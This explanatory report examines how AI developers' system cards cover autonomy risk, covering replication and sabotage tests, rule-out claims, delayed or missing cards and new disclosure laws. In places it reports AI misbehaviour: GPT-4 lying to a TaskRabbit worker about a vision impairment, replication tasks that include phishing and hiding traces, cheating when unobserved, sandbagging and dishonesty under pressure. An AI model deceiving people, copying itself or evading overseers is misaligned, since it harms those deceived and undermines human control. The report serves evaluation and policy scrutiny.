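# What AI developers' system cards show about autonomy risk: coverage, consistency and omissions

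## What a system card is and what it can show about autonomy

A system card is a public report in which an AI developer describes the tests it ran on a new model, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. The developer's own staff write it, and it normally comes out the day the model is released to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, use the name "system card". Google and xAI call theirs model cards, but they serve the same purpose, so this report calls them all system cards.

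No outside body sets the format of a system card, and a document's name is a poor guide to its contents. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprints of Trust* that Meta has 22 system cards that mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see, while Microsoft publishes similar information in "Transparency Notes".

Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI system causes serious harm by acting over long periods without effective human direction. An autonomy evaluation is any test meant to help judge that risk. Outsiders rarely observe these tests, so most of what they know about them comes from what the developer chooses to publish.

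### From model card to system card

The system card descends from the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a record of one or two pages to go with any trained model. They were worried about bias. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and such errors had come to light only after companies put the systems to use. A model card would break down a model's accuracy by age, sex, skin type and other characteristics, and would list the intended uses, test data and known caveats, so that buyers and regulators could compare models.

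The two sample cards in that paper describe a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. It is easier to list what these single-purpose models are not for than to do the same for a general-purpose model that writes and runs code. The template has a heading for ethical considerations but, as *EvalCards* (2025) notes, no dedicated place for safety tests and risk assessments.

The newer term, "system card", came from Meta, whose researchers argued that risk arises from the way data, model and product interact, and that a description of the model alone misses it. In a footnote to its *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023, OpenAI credits model cards and system cards as its inspiration and explains that its analysis often covers usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model.

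### The GPT-4 replication test

Most of the GPT-4 card deals with risks such as false statements, hateful content and weapons advice, but one section covers autonomy. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became the independent group METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help.

ARC wrapped the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to find out whether this program, running on a rented cloud server with a little money and an account for a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current one, and hiring people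 through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website. In an exchange that drew much attention, a TaskRabbit worker asked whether he was talking to a robot, and GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment and needed help with a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep programs out.

ARC found the model "ineffective" at replicating. OpenAI disclosed that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task) and did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need experiments with both the final version and fine-tuning. Those experiments had not been done when GPT-4 was released.

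The launch version of GPT-4, missing from the original evaluation, turned out to be somewhat more capable than the early version. Later in 2023, ARC Evals, the evaluation team now called METR, published results on twelve replication-related tasks, and the launch version completed three more of them than the early version. OpenAI had trained the launch version to be more helpful and less harmful, not to be better at replication. Agents built on the model still completed only the easiest tasks, so the original finding still held. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* later asked people not to regard METR as having audited GPT-4 and described the work as an informal pilot.

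### Three routes to harm

A model that can do the work of AI researchers could help build its successors faster than people can check them. Developers treat this ability as a danger in itself because the risk doesn't depend on the model misbehaving. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the companies' wording for their thresholds as of December 2025. Anthropic's threshold was a model that could fully replace a junior researcher working remotely for the company. OpenAI had two thresholds. The lower one was a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer would as an assistant. The higher one was a generation's worth of model improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

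ARC tested the route in which a model copies itself. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the twelve tasks, uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities to acquire resources, make copies and cope with new obstacles in the wild. A developer cannot switch off a model that runs on servers the developer does not own, and if the model keeps earning money and copying itself, nobody can say in advance how large the damage could get.

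A model can commit sabotage during a task it was legitimately given. If it works for hours with tools and little supervision, it might plant a flaw in security code, or break into a system outside the task because that seems the quickest way to finish. Under its policy, Google DeepMind assesses whether a model understands its own situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. Anthropic has written separate sabotage risk reports, which METR reviewed in October 2025 and March 2026, so someone who reads only the system card may miss some of the evidence.

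### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability test shows what a model can do. The testers tell it to do a dangerous task and see how far it gets. A behavioural test, or propensity test, shows what the model tends to do when it has a choice. The testers set an ordinary task that includes an opportunity for misconduct and count how often the model takes it.

ARC's replication test measured capability, whereas the CAPTCHA lie is evidence about behaviour. That evidence is weak because a single transcript doesn't show how often the model lies, and OpenAI warned in the card that it had cherry-picked its examples. Assessing sabotage risk requires both kinds of test, because a model is currently a threat only if it attempts sabotage and is capable enough to avoid being caught. Behavioural tests can also mislead, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

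Developers can use either kind of test when deciding whether to release a model. xAI's policy, in METR's collection, sets a limit on behaviour. The company may deploy a model if its rate of dishonesty stays below 50 per cent on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

### Frameworks, thresholds and rule-out claims

Limits like these come from safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers name dangerous capabilities and say what safeguards each requires. METR counted twelve companies that had one in December 2025, and a California law now requires large developers to publish one. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained thresholds, levels of capability at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at its "High" level, and even during development for one at "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026,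 identifies Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, for cybersecurity. The wording of the framework may change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way.

A rule-out claim is a developer's conclusion, based on its tests, that a model is below a threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry account of current practice, describes several ways to support such a claim. The developer can show that the model is weaker than an older one it already judged safe, that it lacks a skill the harm would require, or that it fails in an end-to-end simulation of the harmful scenario.

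ARC Evals chose its twelve tasks so that an agent that could not do nearly all of them would be unlikely to replicate. Failing the tasks is therefore evidence that a model lacks the ability, but passing them does not prove that it has it. Once models pass most of a test, the test is saturated and can no longer rule out the ability it measures.

A model's failure on a test is informative only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. Elicitation is what testers do to bring out its best performance, through their choice of tools, prompts, number of attempts and computing budget. Much depends on the scaffolding, the program around the model that lets it run commands and see the results. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) criticizes OpenAI and Google for reporting low replication risk without giving enough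 detail about their scaffolding. The researchers, at Fudan University, used their own scaffolding to test 32 openly available models ten times each. Eleven started a working copy of themselves, though all ranked well below the companies' flagship models on public leaderboards.

That does not refute the companies, because the Fudan systems copied files of their own that they could already reach to a machine they had access to, which is very different from stealing a guarded model out of a company's data centre. But fuller descriptions of the companies' tests would have made it much easier to say how much the two sets of results conflict.

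### The chain from test to conclusion

For a rule-out claim to hold, five things have to be true:

1. The model that the developer tested is the model that it released.
2. The test measures the ability that people fear.
3. The testers got the model's best performance out of it.
4. The score lies below a level that the developer had stated.
5. A model below that level is safe in the respect at issue.

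The conclusion is supported only if all five links hold, so small doubts about each one add up. If each link were 90 per cent likely to hold, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be 59 per cent.

Heron is an invented model whose developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can do a junior AI researcher's job. According to its system card, Heron is below this threshold because it solved 9 of 30 research tasks, or 30 per cent, and the alarm level is 50 per cent.

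Suppose the developer ran the tests six weeks before release, trained Heron further afterwards, and left the dates out of the card. If the extra training let Heron solve three more tasks, the same as the difference between GPT-4's versions, the released model would solve 12 of 30, which is closer to the alarm level but still under it. The tested model may also differ from the one used inside the company. Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff, often starts before release and may involve a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as stages with separate safeguards, and a card about the public version does not cover the first two.

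If ten of Heron's 21 failures happened because the test machine lacked a piece of software, or because Heron refused the request, the score partly reflects the test setup and the refusals, not just Heron's ability. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check for refusals and for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. Unless the developer explains why Heron failed, a reader cannot tell whether the model is weak or the test is flawed. Task length also matters, mainly once a model starts to succeed. A model that fails at an afternoon's work is unlikely to manage a month's, but success at an afternoon's work doesn't show whether it could.

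The number of attempts can change the result more than anything else in this example. Suppose Heron had one try at each task, but the developer did not report the number of tries. Suppose also that Heron has a 10 per cent chance per try of solving each task it failed. Nine more independent tries would give it a 61 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of solving each of those tasks, which comes to about 13 more tasks solved. That would raise the total to 22 of 30, or 73 per cent, far above the alarm level. However, extra tries help only where someone can easily pick out a good answer. This is possible in much AI research because a program can score the results.

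Even comparing a score of 30 per cent with an alarm level of 50 per cent requires care. If the tasks are a fair sample of the work, 9 successes in 30 tasks are consistent with a true success rate of about 17 to 48 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval), which is just below the alarm level. With 12 successes, the range is roughly 25 to 58 per cent, which includes the alarm level. Readers can't work out this range if the card gives only the percentage and not the number of tasks. They also need to know when the developer chose 50 per cent, because a level chosen after the results came in rules nothing out.

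The 50 per cent threshold also needs a separate argument, because a test score can't show that danger begins at that level. A company could run a thousand copies of a model that solves 45 per cent of such tasks, keep the good results, and greatly speed up its research without any one copy matching a junior researcher. Even a perfect argument about research automation would not settle anything about sabotage, since Heron might be a mediocre researcher and still exceed its instructions.

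If a system card leaves something out at any of these points, readers have to take that step of the argument on trust, though the rule-out claim may still be true. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders can rarely establish from public information the exact test conditions, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They add that even an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

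### Coverage, consistency and omission

Coverage means whether the developer reports on a risk in the card. Heron's card covers research automation, but if it omits both self-copying and sabotage, its coverage of autonomy is limited, however good the 30 tasks are.

Consistency means that a developer reports on a risk using the same tests, elicitation and scoring as in other cards, whether its own earlier ones or a competitor's. Reporting can be inconsistent even within one company. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) rated 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they explained their context, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average scores of four Google DeepMind documents, all from 2024, ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

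An omission is relevant information that the developer left out, whether or not it had a good reason. Mitchell and colleagues did not intend model cards to expose trade secrets, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential. But even a justified omission leaves a gap in the chain of evidence. The 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues rated averaged 1.25 for the scope of the tests, 1.15 for the procedures, and 0.35 for access and resources, meaning the testers' type of access and the time and computing power available to them. Heron's 30 per cent depended on such details. The ratings measure only how thoroughly the work was reported, so a low mark does not mean that the tests were poor.

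## Missing, late and thin cards, and what disclosure laws now require

Several models released in 2025 had no system card at launch, so readers could not even look for what the developer had left out. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model, OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 did not need one, and xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. No American law required such a report at the time, so critics held the companies to their own promises.

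### The promises

Google, OpenAI and Meta made the first of these promises in July 2023, at a White House meeting convened by the Biden administration. They agreed to publish a report on every major public release that was more powerful than the best models of the day, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Each report would cover the model's safety evaluations (including those for dangerous capabilities, where the company could responsibly disclose them), its limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. In October 2023 Google and others also agreed to a G7 code of conduct with a similar pledge to report capabilities and limitations publicly.

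Companies made the third promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. xAI signed it, although it had not joined the White House pledge. Signatories agreed to be open about how they assess risk, except where disclosure would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They also agreed to share the withheld details with their home governments and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, take part in the assessments.

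None of the three promises set a deadline or specified which tests a company had to run, and the White House pledge applied only to models above the state of the art. A company that published late, or that judged its model to be behind the leaders, could therefore deny that it had broken its promise, and Google and OpenAI did roughly that.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the model "experimental" and advertised it as well ahead of its rivals on common benchmarks. When Fortune asked about the missing card, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release and that a card was coming. The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that an experimental release was a limited one, meant for gathering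 feedback, and that the card would come when the model went into production. But as TIME later pointed out, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before Doshi spoke.

Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after it released the model. The original version is mostly a description of the model and a table of benchmark scores. The safety results are five automated comparisons with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, such as a 3.6 per cent drop in unsafe text answers. The main safety limitations listed are that the model refuses too often and can sound "preachy". The tests relevant to autonomy are part of Google's safety framework, which the card mentions in one line of a list of evaluation types. The card gives no results from these tests and says a report on dangerous capabilities is "coming soon".

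Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that he thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided as a policy to withhold the results until the full release. He also worried about Google's plan to publish a complete safety report only once per model family, because a version fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave quite differently from the original model. Google said any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

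On 28 April, 34 days after release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that did contain results. It revised the card again on 9 May, and this version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) supplies most of the autonomy information that had been missing:

- **AI research.** Google ran five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that take a skilled person several hours, and left out two that need internet access. The model averaged 0.73 on a scale where 1 equals a good human-written solution. Google concluded that the model could not automate AI research. On whether it could substantially speed research up, for example by doubling the pace, the answer was "likely no", because Google did not yet have a dedicated test.
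- **Undermining human control.** The model solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 challenges in situational awareness, the ability to work out and use the details of its own setting. In one stealth challenge it handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by cheating, as long as an overseer doesn't catch it.
- **Cyberattacks.** The model stayed below both of Google's cyber thresholds, but it reached the alert level for one of them, which concerns help that makes high-impact attacks about ten times cheaper.

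The delay matters because of the cyber result. Google sets its alert levels well below the thresholds, so reaching one means that the next few revisions of a model might be dangerous, not that the model already is. Google was responding with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The public had been using the model for a month before Google told anyone outside the company about this, and the card of 16 April gave no hint of it.

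It is still unclear whether Google ran these tests before 25 March. The April card places them among evaluations "held prior to release". By 9 May the card no longer included that phrase and described the tests in a separate section, without dates. There, Google wrote that results for Gemini 2.0 "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" the thresholds. The spokesperson's statement of 2 April did not mention the framework tests either. If Google released the model based on its predecessor's results, Bankston's first suspicion was at least partly right. The change of wording could also be ordinary editing, and publishing the test dates would have settled the question.

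Google also changed some results between versions of the card. It recalculated the RE-Bench score using the method of METR, which created the benchmark, and replaced the stealth and awareness results with those from newer versions of the tests. One sentence in the May card still puts the model at roughly 10 to 30 per cent of expert performance on RE-Bench, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.73 and may be left over from the earlier calculation. By then Google had also released an updated model. It repeated only some of the cyber tests on that model and inferred the rest from the March version. This follows from how Google uses its alert levels. If a model stays under the alert, Google assumes that successors will stay under the threshold until the next scheduled test. However, Google described the updated model as significantly better at code, and coding is the skill closest to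 what RE-Bench measures.

A longer technical report followed in late June, and Google dates its current card for the model to 27 June. The dispute resumed on 29 August, when the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name every outside tester and the dates of the tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", the government's AI Security Institute.

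That reply left out the order of events. Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after 25 March. The institute's findings may well have been useful, but they could not have influenced the decision to release the model. Google also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, whereas its spring update had mentioned outside testers without naming them.

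The letter's charge of lateness is weaker than its charge about outside testers, since the Seoul text sets no deadline and Google did eventually publish. On outside testers, Google had promised to explain how governments take part, but in April it would not answer reporters who asked about this.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". On 16 April it released o3 and o4-mini with a card. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

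The reason has some merit, because a comparison with a stronger model that has passed its tests can support a rule-out claim. The public figures also support the comparison. Google's May card lists competitors' scores, and o3 is ahead of GPT-4.1 on all six tests for which both have a result. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes real software bugs, o3 scored 69.1 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 54.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of exam questions, o3 scored 20.3 and GPT-4.1 scored 5.4.

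But the argument works only if the stronger model's results are public, and for two days they weren't. It also works only if the weaker model is weaker in every way that matters. GPT-4.1 could take in about a million tokens at once, five times as many as o3, which could help an agent keep track of a long job. The argument also doesn't cover behaviour. A model can be worse at programming than o3 and still be more inclined to lie or overstep its instructions, so a behavioural test of one model can't replace a test of the other.

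Kahn and Nolan raised a different problem, that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed the risk level at which the company would hold a model back. OpenAI was promoting it as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risk below that level. The o3 card suggests an upper limit, since GPT-4.1 is probably no more dangerous than o3 where danger comes from general ability, but there is no measurement of GPT-4.1 itself.

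In May 2025 OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub, with safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1. The scores covered how often a model refused forbidden requests, how well it resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training), how often it made things up, and whether it put OpenAI's instructions above a user's. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, repeated the argument that GPT-4.1 did not need a full card because it brought no new way of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3. The hub had no results on autonomy risks such as AI research, self-copying or sabotage.

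### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and presented it as one of the most capable models in the world, so the excuse OpenAI had used was not open to it. It published no card and gave no reason. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a card existed or was on its way and got no answer.

Researchers at rival companies were unusually open in criticizing xAI. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He acknowledged that he worked for a competitor, and complained that without a card nobody could know what safety training the model had received. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". He said that other companies' reporting also had faults, but that they had at least assessed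 their models and written something down.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, denied that the company had done no testing. He wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals", but gave no results. His reply doesn't answer Marks's questions about which tests xAI had run, whether it had done them properly, and whether the results called for extra safeguards. The reply is some evidence that xAI tested for dangerous capabilities, but it isn't a rule-out claim because it gives no threshold or score.

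Users meanwhile discovered some behaviour that a card might have disclosed. When asked for its opinion on a contested subject, such as Israel and Palestine, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views first. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI changed the model's standing instructions in response. Behavioural tests are meant to catch this kind of unplanned behaviour before release, and here it occurred in a model that was using a search tool by itself. It was not an autonomy failure in the sense of a model escaping control.

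xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, 42 days after the release. The actual day of publication is less certain, because that date is labelled as the last update and TIME was still reporting on 29 August that xAI had published nothing. In the card xAI divides the risks it considers into malicious use and loss of control, so on paper it covers autonomy. What it measured under loss of control was behaviour. On MASK, the test of lying under pressure, Grok 4 was dishonest 43 per cent of the time, fairly close to xAI's limit of 50 per cent.

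The card included no tests of how much the model could do on its own, such as AI research tasks, self-copying or long jobs. Nine months of new models did not obviously change this. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April 2026, keeps a section on loss of control and adds an assessment of dangerous capabilities. That assessment has headings for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, but not for AI research.

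### How long the public waited

Two lesser cases occurred in the same months. In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that browses the web for many minutes and writes a report. OpenAI published its card 22 days later, the same delay as Google's, but the card did include results on autonomy. Meta published a card with Llama 4 in April, but it was about as short as Google's first one and drew the same criticism.

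| Model | Release | First safety document | Gap in days | Autonomy results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | February 2025 | 22 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Only from 28 April, day 34 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April 2025 | 5 April 2025 | 0 | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No card; some scores in May | n/a | No |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | Yes |
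| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August 2025 | 42 | Behaviour only |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September 2026, restricted | By 13 October 2026 | 13 at most | Yes |

The gap in days is a poor measure on its own. Llama 4's card came out on release day without autonomy results, while deep research's card came three weeks late and included them. Within about ten weeks, OpenAI published one card late, one on time and one not at all, so differences in openness between companies can't be the whole explanation. Each time, the company decided what kind of release it was making, and that decision determined whether and when it published a card. Google called its model experimental and OpenAI called its model non-frontier, and users had no say in either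 label.

Google changed its practice most. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published the card and the safety results at the same time. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the automation of AI research and, as an exploratory topic, misalignment. The newsletter writer thezvi gave Google credit for the improvement but was annoyed that it still did not name the outside testers, because named testers could at least confirm the basic facts.

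Google disclosed much more about Gemini 4 Argon, its flagship of autumn 2026. The card has 14 pages and the accompanying safety report has 217. Going by its contents list, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes a long chapter to loss of control, with separate assessments of automated AI research, the overall risk of losing control, and the model's alignment. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the summary, in which Google states that it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching several of its capability levels, including one for stealth and situational awareness, a subject the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card did not cover.

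The report is 217 pages long, but thezvi found it frustrating because it often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant. Google also compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, apparently choosing whichever made Argon look better.

The question of when a release begins comes up again with Argon. Google announced the model on 30 September 2026. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that the first users were members of the Fairwind Program, which is for governments and trusted partners, and that developers and the general public would follow. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists Argon's card as updated on 13 October, the same day Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The index shows only the latest date, so an earlier version of the card may have been online before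 then. If not, the first users had the model for up to 13 days without a card.

Meta has moved in the same direction. It has a Safety & Preparedness Report for Muse Spark, the model that succeeded Llama 4. Samadi examines this report, among others, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, and warns that such documents can be candid and detailed but still give the public a summary of the company's judgement without enough of the record to trace how the company reached it.

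The record is thinner for Chinese developers. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten evaluations for biological and chemical weapons for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. The entry for DeepSeek's R1 is "None". DeepSeek lets anyone download its model weights, the files that make up the trained model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can restrict it if a late test finds a problem, but DeepSeek can't recall downloaded copies, so a test after release comes too late to stop people from using them.

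### California's SB 53

California was the first state to replace developers' promises with a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", which it defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year.

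A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, or at the same time. The basic report is little more than a product label, with the release date, the languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of four things:

1. the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its own safety framework;
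2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
4. the other steps it took to follow the framework.

Under the law, a system card counts as the report if it contains all this. A developer may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

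Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they give the office in writing. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and any incident that poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Internal use matters particularly for autonomy risk, because a model could sabotage research or copy itself inside the company before any release. Some safety researchers thought the fuss over release-day cards was misplaced for that reason. SB 53 addresses that danger, but the summaries and incident reports it requires are exempt from public records requests.

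The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex concerns the second requirement. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

How much a report must say about autonomy risk depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Self-copying and some kinds of sabotage fit the last category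 well, but the definition doesn't include speeding up AI research. A developer whose framework has a threshold for research automation will probably report on it anyway, but one without such a threshold could say nothing about the subject and still comply.

### What SB 53 would have caught in 2025

If the law had been in force in 2025, Grok 4 would have been the clearest violation. xAI has not published how much computing power it used for the model, but outside estimates put it at several times 10²⁶ operations. Affiliates' revenue also counts towards the revenue test, and xAI had merged with X, formerly Twitter, which takes in billions of dollars a year. The report would have been due on 9 July, with summaries of the tests that Hendrycks mentioned. Even if xAI had not counted as "large", it would still have had to publish the basic report.

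The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have violated SB 53 too. Google keeps its training figures secret, so whether the model crossed the law's computing threshold is an inference from its size and date. The "experimental" label would not have helped Google much. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once third parties can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have claimed that exception on 25 March, when it was asking for feedback, but hardly after it had opened the model to all its free users. The first April card would have been late, and also deficient because it summarised no results from the framework. The 28 April version would have come closer to complying.

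Google might have been able to comply with the law by relying on tests of an earlier model. The law asks for a summary of the assessments that a developer carried out under its own framework, and Google's framework calls for tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability, not for every model. Google could have reported that it had tested Gemini 2.0, found a wide margin and inferred that 2.5 was safe. Even such a thin report would have told the public on the first day that the evidence came from a different model, which nobody outside Google knew for a month.

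It is unclear whether SB 53 would have required a report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI did not consider the model "frontier" because it wasn't the company's best. SB 53 requires a report for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how it compares with the developer's other models. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4.1, and a model the company considered second-tier may well have fallen below that threshold.

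Thin cards are harder to address by law than missing ones. SB 53 requires summaries but leaves their length and content to the developer. It doesn't specify how many tasks a test must contain, how many attempts the model gets, or which version of the model the developer must test. The card for Heron, the invented model that solved 9 of 30 tasks, would comply even without dates or any mention of elicitation.

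### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have their own measures, the RAISE Act and SB 315 respectively. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a stricter bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign on condition that it was amended to be close to California's law. A developer that publishes a full report for California will therefore have done most of the work New York requires. The two states differ more in incident reporting and oversight. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee them. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

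The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

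The main document under the code is the Safety and Security Model Report, which the public doesn't see. A signatory gives it to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, though it may deliver an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. Every report has to assess four risks, including loss of control. The public gets a summarised version only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer may remove from that summary whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

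The code also contains a stricter form of OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1. A signatory may do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed in full. It must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known difference in capabilities or tendencies that would add risk. GPT-4.1 would have passed the benchmark test against o3. OpenAI would still have had to give the AI Office evidence about GPT-4.1's much longer context window and address the lack of any behavioural comparison between the two models.

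## Task tests of AI research, software engineering and self-replication

SB 53 and the European code largely let developers choose their tests, and for autonomy most have chosen task tests. Testers give a model a job that a programmer or AI researcher might do, along with an isolated computer that has tools for editing and running code. The model works until it submits an answer or runs out of time. A program usually scores the result, for instance by running hidden checks on the model's code or measuring how much faster the code has become.

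Automatic scoring lets a company repeat a test cheaply on every new model, but it limits what the test can cover. A program can check whether a bug is fixed, but not whether a research question was worth asking or whether someone should have dropped a project a month earlier. Such decisions are a large part of a researcher's job.

### OpenAI's tests up to spring 2026

OpenAI calls the risk that a model speeds up AI research "AI self-improvement". The High threshold in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) is a model equivalent to a "performant mid-career research engineer". OpenAI ruled out that level for GPT-5.3-Codex based on two tests.

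Monorepo-Bench uses a large repository of OpenAI's own code. The model gets the code from before a change and a written description of what the change should do. It edits the files with command-line tools and Python, and succeeds only if all the hidden tests for that task pass. A model that does well can carry out a clearly specified programming request. OpenAI did not report how long its engineers take to make the same changes.

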